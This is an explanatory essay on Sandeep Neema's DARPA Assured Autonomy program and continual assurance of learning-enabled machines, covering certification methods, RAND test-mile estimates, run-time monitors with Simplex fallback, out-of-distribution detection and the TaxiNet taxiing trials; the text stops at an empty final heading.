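# Sandeep Neema's case that learning-enabled systems need continual assurance

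## How safety-critical machines were certified before 2017

Sandeep Neema, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, argued that a machine with learned parts needs safety checks for as long as it runs, not only before it goes into service. He built a research program, Assured Autonomy, around that argument at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, which announced the program in 2017. When he joined the agency as a program manager in July 2016, a DARPA biography described him as a research associate professor at Vanderbilt and a senior scientist at its Institute for Software Integrated Systems. One of his fields was model-based design, an older tradition in which engineers build a mathematical model of a machine, then analyze and simulate the model before they build the real thing. He had already worked on several DARPA projects as a university researcher. A later DARPA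 profile, *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, says he became a professor at Vanderbilt in August 2020 and left the agency in September 2022.

### Requirements, code and tests

Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe and does what it should. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that the system meets its safety requirements. Civil aviation is a convenient example because it has a very good safety record and strict rules for software, set out in a guideline called DO-178C. The NASA researcher Alwyn Goodloe describes the process in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*.

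Engineers begin by setting requirements and analyzing hazards, which includes listing the ways the system could fail. They use both to write a specification exact enough to test against. It usually takes the form "if condition ψ holds before program S starts, then S will finish in a state where φ holds." For a brake, ψ might be that the driver has pressed the pedal, and φ that the brake pressure exceeds a set value. Any run that starts with ψ true and ends with φ false counts as a fault.

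Engineers then produce the design and the code. At each step they have to show which requirement a piece of the design serves, a practice called traceability. Tracing in both directions reveals requirements that no code implements, as well as code that serves no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. Conservative coding rules also ban recursion and the allocation of memory while the program runs, which puts a known limit on the resources it can use.

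Testing has to show that the software meets its requirements, does nothing unintended and tolerates the faults that the safety analysis predicted. Coverage metrics measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must enter and leave the code at every possible point, make every decision produce both true and false, give every condition inside a decision both values, and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For a rule that applies the brakes if an obstacle is close and the car is moving, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the obstacle close, and one with only the car moving. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", either of the last two tests would expose the mistake.

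Engineers assemble this evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that links it to claims about the system's safety. In *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides from August 2017, Neema put the assurance case at the end of the ordinary engineering sequence, after requirements, design, development and testing. In his account, model-based design strengthens the evidence because engineers can run simulations and mathematical proofs on the model as well as tests on the machine. But he restricted the method to systems that do not learn and that work in well-characterized environments.

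Nearly all certification work happens at design time, before the system is deployed. The certified design is then supposed to stay the same at run time, while the system operates. Goodloe notes that civil aviation repeats its safety analyses whenever someone changes the system. Defense buyers worked in a similar way. SERC (2015), a Pentagon-funded systems engineering center, wrote that a system cannot go into use until the customer judges it fit on the evidence. It also saw that this would be a problem for systems that must adapt, and called for quick and affordable recertification of them.

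### What a trained network does to the process

A learning-enabled component is a part of a machine, such as a trained neural network, whose behavior comes from data rather than written rules. A learning-enabled system is a computer-controlled physical machine that contains at least one such component. Neema illustrated the difference these components make with two kinds of electronic brake. With the manual kind, the driver presses a pedal and software passes the command to the brakes. With the automated kind, the car brakes by itself to avoid a collision, using a camera, a neural network that interprets the picture, and a controller that learns how the car responds. According to Neema, engineers can provide safety assurance for the manual brake but not for the automated one.

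The automated brake poses two different problems for certification. Its controller may go on learning while the car drives, in which case the machine on the road is no longer the one the authority approved. Its vision network is hard to certify through the conventional process even if engineers train it, freeze it and install it like any other software.

Learned components are hard to specify. Goodloe asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. An engineer can collect gigabytes of bird pictures, but nobody knows how to write a specification that separates hummingbirds from cardinals, which is usually why the engineer turned to machine learning. The safety engineers Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), had likewise argued that the requirements for self-driving cars are implicit in the training data. Without written requirements,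 engineers have nothing to trace to the network's parameters. No single parameter corresponds to a requirement either, because training adjusts all the parameters together until the outputs fit the examples.

Code coverage fails for neural networks because the program that runs one consists mostly of multiplications and additions with very little branching, so a handful of images will execute almost every line. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead, but Goodloe considers such coverage easy to reach and "not very meaningful either". A tester also needs to know the right answer for each input. For a network, that usually means using examples held back from training, which support a statistical claim about similar inputs but provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

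Engineers can state a few properties of networks exactly. The best known is local robustness. A network N is robust at an input x₀ if every input x within a distance δ of x₀ receives the same label, N(x) = N(x₀). Software can prove this for small networks, though Goodloe reports that the methods scale badly. Local robustness also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since a network that labels a pedestrian a mailbox, and keeps doing so when the image changes slightly, satisfies the definition.

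Goodloe sees hope for some learning-enabled systems. Engineers already know how to build aircraft collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write a specification for a learned version and check the network against it. Perception, which self-driving cars need, is the hard case.

### Why more test miles cannot fill the gap

If nobody can inspect the network against a specification, the obvious alternative is to drive the car and count the crashes, but showing that the death rate is low takes a great many miles. If the true rate were r deaths per mile, a fleet would have a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of covering n miles without a death. To claim with 95% confidence after such a run that the rate is below r, that chance must be at most 5%. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r). When r is tiny, this is close to 3/r, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r.

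American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate was no higher. That is about three times the average distance between deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. When the report came out, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, roughly half of one percent of the distance. Koopman and Wagner applied the same factor of three to New York's taxis, which had one critical crash per 134 million miles in 2015, and arrived at about 400 million test miles.

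And 275 million is the optimistic number, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock went on to harder questions, with these results for deaths:

| What the test must show | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths; rate no higher than for human drivers | 275 million | 12.5 |
| The car's death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Rate 20% below human drivers, 95% confidence | 5 billion | 225 |
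| The same, with 80% power | 11 billion | 518 |
| Rate 5% below human drivers, 95% confidence and 80% power | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 |

Power is the probability that the test detects a real improvement. With 5 billion miles it is only 50%, so a car that was 20% safer would fail the test half the time. The 11 billion miles comes from the formula n = λ₁((z₁ + z₂)/(λ₀ − λ₁))², where λ₀ is the human death rate, λ₁ is a rate 20% lower, and z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 are the standard normal values for 95% confidence and 80% power. Small improvements take so many miles to prove because the difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator. At the assumed rate, the test fleet would also kill about 99 people over those 11 billion miles.

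Neema opened his slides with this result, given as "11B miles, 500 years, $6B" and credited to RAND. The miles and years match RAND's report, whose summary also rounds 518 years down to 500. The $6 billion does not appear in the body of the report, and Neema does not explain it in the slides. It works out at about 55 cents a mile, close to the 54 cents that the US tax authority allowed for business driving in 2016, so it may be the miles multiplied by an ordinary running cost, though this is a guess. That calculation would leave out the cost of the cars' sensors and of the engineers.

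Richard Young disputed the 11 billion figure in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), objecting that RAND and two companies with similar estimates had all relied on the Gaussian distribution. Using methods from epidemiology, he concluded that millions of miles would typically suffice in California, the United States as a whole and China, though Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, would need 1.9 billion. He also used a different criterion, a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes instead of a 20% improvement. The choice of target greatly affects the result, since even under RAND's own formula a car that halved the death rate would need only about 1.1 billion miles. The estimates in the billions are therefore uncertain, but the case for looking beyond road tests does not depend on them, and the 275 million figure does not rely on the Gaussian.

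Kalra and Paddock concluded that road testing would not be enough, and recommended simulation, scenario tests, pilot studies and regulation that adapts as evidence comes in. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* complains that press and commentators turned this into a claim that nobody can ever test self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock also pointed out that verifying each change in a car's performance would take many millions of miles more, a problem for any car whose software keeps changing.

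Aviation specialists already knew this. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the RAND paper cited neither of two aerospace papers that preceded it by almost a quarter of a century. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and by the 3/r rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. This is a large part of why aviation relies so heavily on requirements, tracing and coverage, methods that don't work on a trained network.

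### What the Pentagon had already concluded

By the time Neema arrived at DARPA, two Pentagon documents had addressed much of the same problem. One of them, published in mid-2015 by a working group on autonomous systems, was a strategy for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Neema's slides quote a passage from it that described full testing of autonomous systems as "increasingly infeasible" and existing methods as insufficient by themselves.

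In March 2016, four months before Neema joined DARPA, Stuart Young set out the group's program in *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area* (2016) as one of its three chairs. Three of its five goals were better tools for writing testable requirements, designs that yield evidence at every level, and evidence that accumulates from early research through to operational trials. The two most relevant here were run-time prediction and recovery, in which software monitors a system as it operates and heads off bad decisions, and assurance arguments, in the form of reusable assurance cases assembled from blocks of earlier evidence. One research topic in the slides was how to balance design-time analysis, which covers only some conditions, against real-time verification in unexpected ones.

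The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, went further on learning in its June study of autonomy. It said that systems that change themselves with every use "will outgrow their initial verification and validation", and that the Pentagon's methods were inadequate for software that learns and adapts. The Board reasoned that nobody can test such software exhaustively, because it has no single correct answer and its answers change with experience. Evaluation therefore has to continue throughout the system's life, and the Board recommended standards for continuous verification and validation. It suggested trying this first on logistics software, since experts can quickly judge whether a supply plan is good.

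The Board also divided the work between design time and run time, much as Neema later would. It said designers should establish trustworthiness before deployment, and the system should let people notice and handle the inevitable variations afterwards. It described a robot that could carry a simulator of itself, test each incoming command in it, and execute the command only if the predicted outcome obeyed a fixed set of rules. Neema's slides quote the Board on why the military needs to trust autonomous systems, but not these more technical passages, which are closer to his own proposal.

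Others had already made Neema's diagnosis and proposed monitoring systems while they run, but the Pentagon lacked tested methods. The Defense Science Board asked for test techniques specific to autonomy in 2012, and in 2016 it still wrote that learning systems required research. By Stuart Young's figures, only 6 to 9 percent of the Pentagon's autonomy development budget for fiscal year 2015 was going into new methods of testing and verification. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists the unknown performance of black-box components in untested scenarios among its challenges.

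## Neema's argument and his proposal, 2017 to 2021

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy on August 16, 2017, and Neema's slides for it date from the day before. He made his four-premise argument in slides and short quotations, so readers have to assemble it, partly from DARPA text that names no author.

1. Engineers developed the existing safety standards mainly for machines with a human in the loop, and the standards don't extend to highly autonomous machines that learn. Neema said this in the announcement from DARPA (2017).
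2. Current assurance methods assume that systems, once deployed, "do not learn and evolve". These are also Neema's words, from the same announcement.
3. Learned behavior is hard to predict. In his August 2017 slides Neema wrote that learning from data leads to "unpredictable emergent behavior in operation". The unsigned, undated web page for Neema's program has a stronger phrase, "inherently unpredictable".
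4. Trials and simulation reveal little about rare disasters. This comes from the unsigned part of the 2017 announcement, which grants simulation "very little confidence" for unlikely events with grave consequences. Neema's own slides have only the RAND estimate of the test miles required.

He concluded that assurance can only be provisional when a machine enters service, and has to continue while it runs.

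Neema didn't explain why the human in the loop matters. Presumably a driver or pilot handles situations the designers didn't foresee, and without one the machine has to handle them itself. The last two premises imply that evidence gathered before deployment will be incomplete, but not that evidence gathered afterwards will fill the gap. Someone could accept both premises and conclude that engineers need better proofs, or that such machines shouldn't be used for dangerous jobs. Whether monitoring can fill the gap depends on the technical proposal.

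Neema restated the problem in a panel talk on January 28, 2021. The panel's slides appear in *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research. His title slide gives the year as 2020, apparently by mistake. "Data is the specification!" he wrote, and he called classical notions of coverage meaningless, much as Goodloe did. He also wrote that undefined behaviors "lurk around regions of well-defined behavior". A network can be accurate on one set of pictures and fail on slightly different ones, with no marked boundary between them. His last item was that the environment and the system are "both non-stationary", meaning they change over time. His list omits the human in the loop and the rare disasters.

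### Two reasons to keep checking

That last item combines two reasons for run-time assurance. Neema had also combined them a year earlier in DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), where he spoke of assurance "when the system and environment are evolving". A machine can change because it keeps learning, and even one whose network no longer changes after training can encounter surroundings that its training didn't cover. Neema's automated brake has both problems because it uses a learning controller and a trained vision network.

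A machine that keeps learning after it is certified has to be assessed again, but not necessarily while it is operating. Developers can train an improved version offline, check it and then install it, or they can forbid learning in operation altogether. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which Neema's program funded, Asaadi, Denney and Pai agreed that learning in operation can invalidate an accepted assurance case. But they thought it made more sense to update the argument between missions, since its main purpose is to convince people. Only a machine that has to learn during a mission needs its assurance updated as it learns.

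Neema may well have had machines that keep learning in mind. His slides describe a robot ship that would begin by recognizing objects and, in the last phase of the program, learn its own dynamics and those of a vessel it was following. Few machines worked that way, though. Hava Siegelmann, who had run a DARPA program on machines that keep learning, wrote in her slides for the 2021 panel that current AI is "frozen after programming & training".

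A changed environment affects frozen networks too. The certificate still describes the machine correctly, but the road no longer matches the conditions covered by the evidence. A workshop check can't show whether they match, because that depends on what is in front of the camera at the moment. This is the better argument for monitoring during operation, and it applies whether or not deployed machines keep learning.

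Ordinary machines also meet conditions that their designers never planned for, but engineers can list the temperatures and pressures that a manual brake tolerates, and a sensor can check each one. Nobody has written such a list for a vision network. The case for monitoring therefore depends more on the claim that "Data is the specification!" than on the better-known complaint about systems that learn and evolve.

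DARPA's definition of a learning-enabled component blurs the difference further. It describes behavior driven by "background knowledge" that the component acquires and updates while operating, but the same paragraph explicitly includes classifiers trained on labeled examples. Many such classifiers never update.

### How continual assurance would work

The program page defines continual assurance as assurance of safety and correct function that is "provided provisionally at design time" and then "continually monitored, updated, and evaluated at operation-time". The word "provisionally" fits poorly with the goal in Neema's slides to "guarantee" safety properties in adversarial environments. The announcement contrasted his approach with standards that prescribe a development process. Researchers would instead state safety goals explicitly and produce evidence that the machine meets them.

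Neema divided the work into four technical areas:

- Design for Assurance covered tools for designing and verifying machines with learned parts.
- Assurance Monitoring and Control covered the software that watches the machine, along with training methods that respect safety limits.
- Dynamic Assurance covered assurance cases that a computer can evaluate during operation.
- Integration and Experimentation Platforms supplied the vehicles and the test problems.

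Conditional evidence connects the areas. Ordinary evidence supports a safety claim C directly, while conditional evidence, marked E′ in Neema's diagrams, supports only "if A holds, then C". For example, A might be the assumption that the camera's images resemble the training images. An assurance monitor checks A at run time. If A fails, C may still be true, but the evidence no longer supports it. Neema labeled the term without defining it, so this reading relies on his diagrams and on his remark that the design teams might supply the conditions to monitor. He wanted monitors for hard safety limits, constraints on the system's architecture, and distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in operation and the training data.

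When a monitor raises an alarm, the machine needs to fall back on a simpler behavior that engineers already trust. The model for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper and Neema listed in 2021 among the program's approaches to recovery. Sha's doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) summarized the design as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and engineers don't have to prove it correct because a small, verified decision module watches the machine's state. The module hands over to the high-assurance controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

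Learned perception complicates Simplex because the decision module needs an accurate estimate of the machine's state, and in the automated brake the network itself supplies the distance to the obstacle. If the network reports 30 meters when the true distance is 20, the decision module uses the wrong distance too. This is why the monitors examine the pictures as well as the car's motion. Simplex also needs a fallback that is safe in the circumstances, such as stopping, which is usually possible for a car but not for an aircraft in flight.

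A dynamic assurance case is an assurance case that software re-evaluates as data arrives from the monitors. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, contrast it with the traditional static kind, which engineers write at design time to get a system approved. They note that the argument in a static case shouldn't change often, since having to change it after the system has operated means it was invalid to begin with. A dynamic case can keep the same argument throughout a mission, while the conditions that hold, and therefore the claims that still have support, change from second to second.

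### One alarm in an automatic brake

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Cai and Koutsoukos used funding from Neema's program to build something close to his automated brake in a driving simulator. They trained a vision network on 8,160 images to estimate the distance to a stopped car. Its average error on test images was 0.56 meters. A second learned component used the estimate to brake and was meant to stop the car one to three meters short. The simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, but it never exceeded 20 in training. The evidence that the car stops in time therefore applies only when the images look like those taken in light rain or none.

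The monitor is another network, which scores how strange each new picture looks. Cai and Koutsoukos collected 2,040 further ordinary images for comparison. For a new picture, p is the share of these images that look at least as strange. If 20 of them do (an invented number), p is about 0.01. A single strange picture proves little, and in one harmless run a speed limit sign was enough to disturb the scores. One version of the monitor therefore combines the last N = 10 pictures, half a second of driving, into

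M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε,

which grows large only when many of the p-values are small. For ten invented values of 0.5, M is about 0.2. For ten values of 0.01, it is about 180 million. The alarm sounds when M crosses a threshold.

In one light-rain run, the car began 98 meters from the obstacle at 97 km/h and stopped two meters short of it after seven seconds. In another run, the rain level rose above 20 after two seconds, the network's error grew to almost 11 meters, and the car crashed. At a setting that produced no false alarms, the monitor took 0.9 seconds on average to detect such rain, so the alarm would have come about 2.9 seconds into the run.

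Cai and Koutsoukos ended each test run at the alarm, so they didn't test a fallback. A rough calculation suggests that one could have worked. Suppose the car started as in the light-rain run and slowed at the same steady rate. At 2.9 seconds it would be moving at 16 meters per second with 36 meters to go. If an emergency brake slowed it at a = 5 m/s², a figure invented for this example, the car would stop in v²/2a, or about 26 meters, with 10 meters to spare. After the alarm, a dynamic assurance case would no longer use the evidence about the network's accuracy, and would support its claim with ordinary evidence about the emergency brake. With only 20 meters left, a correct alarm would have come too late for the brake to stop the car in time, so the assurance case should also cover the monitor's delay.

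Over 200 runs, the monitors missed none of the 92 with heavy rain and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108, depending on the settings. These results are good, but the sample is small. By the formula for crash-free test miles, 92 runs without a miss show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3.2% for this simulated rain. The theory behind the p-values limits false alarms but not misses. It also assumes that the order of the pictures doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of successive video frames.

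The monitor also detects strange images, which don't always signal danger. In a separate experiment with a self-driving controller, Cai and Koutsoukos painted misleading lines on the simulated road. Their method raised the alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Stopping for every strange image could itself cause accidents. Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, warned on the 2021 panel that run-time monitors create additional testing requirements.

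### The program's targets

Neema's slides gave numerical targets, which he marked as illustrations. Research teams were to propose their own measures along the same lines.

| Measure | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (15 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that verification can handle | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Monitoring overhead | 50% | 30% | 10% |
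| Items of conditional evidence | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, from 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

The number of dimensions is roughly the number of quantities needed to describe the machine's state, such as position and speed. Neema put the starting point at just over ten dimensions, and at zero for machines with learned components.

The meaning of the overhead target depends on what the monitor's running time is compared with. Cai and Koutsoukos's fastest monitor took 2.2 milliseconds per picture, which was 56% of the vision network's 3.9 milliseconds but only about 4% of the 50 milliseconds between pictures. Their slowest took 75 milliseconds and couldn't have kept up. They measured these times on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking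 Systems*, point out that on a car's own hardware, giving the monitor more time leaves less for the network. They estimated that designing the two together cut risk by 42.3% with the same resources.

The last row is the most ambitious, because a thousandth of 10,000 to 100,000 trials is only 10 to 100. Even with no failures, 100 trials would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3%, and ten would show only that it is below 26%. Almost all the confidence would have to come from proofs, simulation and monitoring. DARPA expressed little faith in simulation for rare events in its own announcement, so Neema asked for simulators that search for unexpected behavior instead of replaying typical conditions.

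### The dispute over numerical confidence

In 2017 Neema wanted assurance cases that software could assess for "validity and confidence", and by 2021 his diagram labeled this part of the program "Quantify Assurance". Fifteen months before DARPA announced the program, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway had published a long objection to the idea, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They examined twelve methods for calculating how much confidence an assurance case deserves and found counterexamples to nine. One of these nine methods was by Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, who later worked on Neema's program, and Ibrahim Habli.

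One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples is a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the method they examined rated support for the overall safety claim at 0.801. When they cut the support for one hazard's elimination from 0.8 to 0.05, the score fell only to 0.765, and the case still passed because the good evidence for the other hazards masked the weakness. When they relabeled nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, although neither the machine nor the evidence had changed. They also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that experts must supply for such methods. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

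The problem is worse at run time. An engineer reading an assurance case before deployment may notice the one bad item behind a high score, but software that triggers a fallback when confidence drops below a threshold checks only the score.

Asaadi and colleagues responded by measuring confidence in the machine's behavior instead of in the argument. For an unmanned aircraft that taxis by camera, they calculated the probability that it was within two meters of the runway's centerline. This is an improvement because observers can check the number against the aircraft's true position. However, their model divides the possible positions into nine intervals, seven of them within the two-meter limit, and treats all nine as equally likely when the inputs are unfamiliar. It then gives a probability of 7/9, or 78%, without any information about where the aircraft is. Graydon and Holloway had warned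 about this sort of ambiguity, noting that a figure like 80% means little unless someone has specified the decision that follows from it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, a report for a later DARPA program, answer the counterexamples. In their method, reviewers must search for objections and establish that the argument is logically sound before they calculate confidence. A hazard with support of 0.05 would fail the logical review, so its low score could not be hidden in an average. They call the relabeling example contrived, because dividing the evidence into smaller pieces should also lower the confidence in each piece. They accept that their probabilities are subjective judgments, and report that few participants in studies of assurance case review were very enthusiastic about numbers.

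The logical review, rather than the arithmetic, deals with the hidden hazard. The report includes no experiment showing that different reviewers reach similar figures or that low figures predict accidents, though Graydon and Holloway had proposed both tests. A dynamic assurance case can avoid much of the dispute by testing each essential condition separately and triggering the fallback when any test fails. The brake's monitor already works this way, and its threshold can be checked against simulated crashes.

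## What the trials showed and how the approach changed, 2018 to 2026

The first phase of Assured Autonomy lasted 18 months and ended with demonstrations on an aircraft, an Army vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA's account of all three, published in January 2020, contains almost no numbers. The teams' papers and slides include some figures, mostly for the aircraft and mostly from simulation.

### The three vehicles

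Boeing supplied a small test aircraft that used a camera to taxi. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the runway's centerline and the angle between its heading and that line, and conventional software steered. During the live trial, the assurance software detected an obstacle and routed the aircraft around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the assurance software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

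HRL Laboratories, a research company, worked with the Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Its researchers used mathematical analysis to find situations in which a network would be unsafe, then confirmed in a simulator that those situations led to unsafe behavior. On the real vehicle, a learned component sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles while the vehicle followed a planned path. HRL's computer-checked proofs of safety applied to a mathematical model, so a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behavior departed from that model. DARPA reported "significant performance improvements over a baseline system" without describing the baseline or the size of the improvement.

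Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. According to DARPA, the learned component greatly reduced the mission's time and energy use, and did the work of several missions in one. These gains in performance are little evidence of safety. Neema said that "important work needs to be done" before anyone could deploy the technologies. He wanted the second phase to cover more hazards and cope better with changes in the environment.

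### Why the taxiing network failed

The best evidence concerns Boeing's network, TaxiNet. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested it in a flight simulator in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. The researchers made the task harder by placing the aircraft up to eight meters to one side and up to 30 degrees off course at the start, and they varied the time of day, clouds and rain. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 meters and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

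Some of the causes were easy to find. The network did badly in dim early-morning light, and it steered off the runway near a crossing with another runway, where the painted lines disappear. But it also failed on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow appeared in the images shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results stopped. They also repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, so the fault lay in the network rather than the steering software.

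An engineer listing hazards could easily have missed the shadow, so the experiment supports Neema's case for using simulators to search for unexpected behavior. The support is stronger because Boeing hadn't told the researchers which pictures it had used for training.

They then retrained the network on new pictures.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
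|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures from the trouble spots | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better near the crossing but worse than the other two retrained versions along the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues also tried training the second version further on more pictures of the crossing, but its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. They called a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, but noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy.

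### Collins's run-time assurance architecture

Collins Aerospace assumed that the network would have defects and built protection around it. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, described a version of the Simplex design with four monitors:

- The GPS monitor estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline by adding up its GPS velocity over time.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects errors that build up in the GPS estimate.
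- The inertial monitor works from measured accelerations when both of the others are unavailable.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the network's pictures resemble its training data, which helps to decide when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

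Collins Aerospace tested the design by deliberately training the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and then used to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Cofer's slides show the monitors intervening to keep the aircraft safe, and Collins reports that they were effective against a "simulated defect". Neither source gives the number of runs or the rate of missed interventions.

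Cofer himself asked the more basic question of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can on a runway, because GPS and edge detection measure the same distance the network estimates. Nothing comparable exists for recognizing a pedestrian, so the design's success with taxiing doesn't show that it would work for a self-driving car.

Collins and Boeing later ran tests on aircraft in flight. Their conference paper on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network dates from September 2022, according to the references in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In the setup Cofer (2023) described in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, one test aircraft played the intruder. On the other, the network generated a route around it and a conventional planner generated an alternative.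 Run-time software predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed whether they would stay far enough apart, and chose a plan. The demonstrations included a moving storm and an intentionally defective network, but Cofer's slides again give no success rates.

Formal analysis worked better here than on TaxiNet because the network received positions, headings and speeds instead of pictures. Collins and Boeing researchers confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. They also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Engineers can find such a defect before a flight, which is a good argument for doing as much analysis as possible at design time.

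### How a monitor decides that a picture is unusual

Vanderbilt's monitors, including the one in the simulated automatic brake, use a statistical method called inductive conformal prediction. Karsai sets out the steps in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*. Engineers divide their data into a training set and a calibration set, and train the network only on the first. They also choose a score that measures how unusual an input is. One such score measures how poorly a second network reconstructs a picture after compressing it, since reconstructions tend to be poor for pictures unlike those in training. The engineers then calculate and store the score for every calibration picture.

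If k of the n calibration pictures score at least as high as a new picture, its p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose 4 of 999 calibration pictures look at least as unusual as the new one. Counting the new picture itself adds 1 to both numbers, so p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less will raise one here.

The method limits false alarms if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the pictures is equally likely. An ordinary new picture is then equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 pictures are ranked from most to least unusual. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%, and ties can only lower it. The argument works for any score and any network, which makes the method attractive for components that nobody can specify.

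The calculation concerns only ordinary pictures, so it puts no limit on missed failures. If the score were a random number, false alarms would still stay at 1%, but the monitor would catch only 1% of the dangerous pictures. Even a sensible score can miss some. A camera in thick fog might produce an almost uniform gray picture that the second network reconstructs very well, giving a high p and no alarm. Karsai notes that the combined test, which looks for runs of small p-values, can't be expected to react if the values cluster anywhere else. A network can also make a large error on a picture that looks normal.

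The limit on false alarms is also an average across all ordinary pictures. If 1% of them show dusk, the monitor could raise an alarm at every dusk picture and still meet a 1% limit. At 20 pictures a second, a 1% rate would mean a false alarm about every five seconds, so the brake's monitor combined many p-values.

Successive video frames are only approximately exchangeable, so a single odd but harmless scene can produce ten small p-values in a row. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, accept the approximation for a short window if the camera takes pictures much faster than the scene changes. They also leave out the ones normally added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value formula. This makes little difference with 999 calibration pictures, but with only 50, an ordinary picture would have a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher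 than all of them and getting p = 0. A monitor set to 1% would therefore raise false alarms about 2% of the time.

Karsai lists three possible causes of an alarm: a rare picture of a familiar kind, something truly new, or calibration data that were never independent samples. The alarm doesn't show which one it was, and the machine has to respond before anyone can find out.

### Results against the program's targets

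DARPA does not appear to have published results against the numerical targets in Neema's 2017 slides, and its account of the first phase mentions none of them. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox, workshops, a competition for verifying neural networks, and publications. These are useful, but they don't show whether the program reduced physical trials a thousandfold or handled 100 dimensions.

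In one of Karsai's examples, his colleagues proved that VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, kept the same answer when they added a noise pattern, multiplied by at most 0.00000002, to a picture. The proof took about ten minutes on one processor core. VGG16 is a large network by the standards of verification, but the proof covers only a tiny change in one direction, and a shadow across a runway changes a picture far more.

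### The cost of falling back too often

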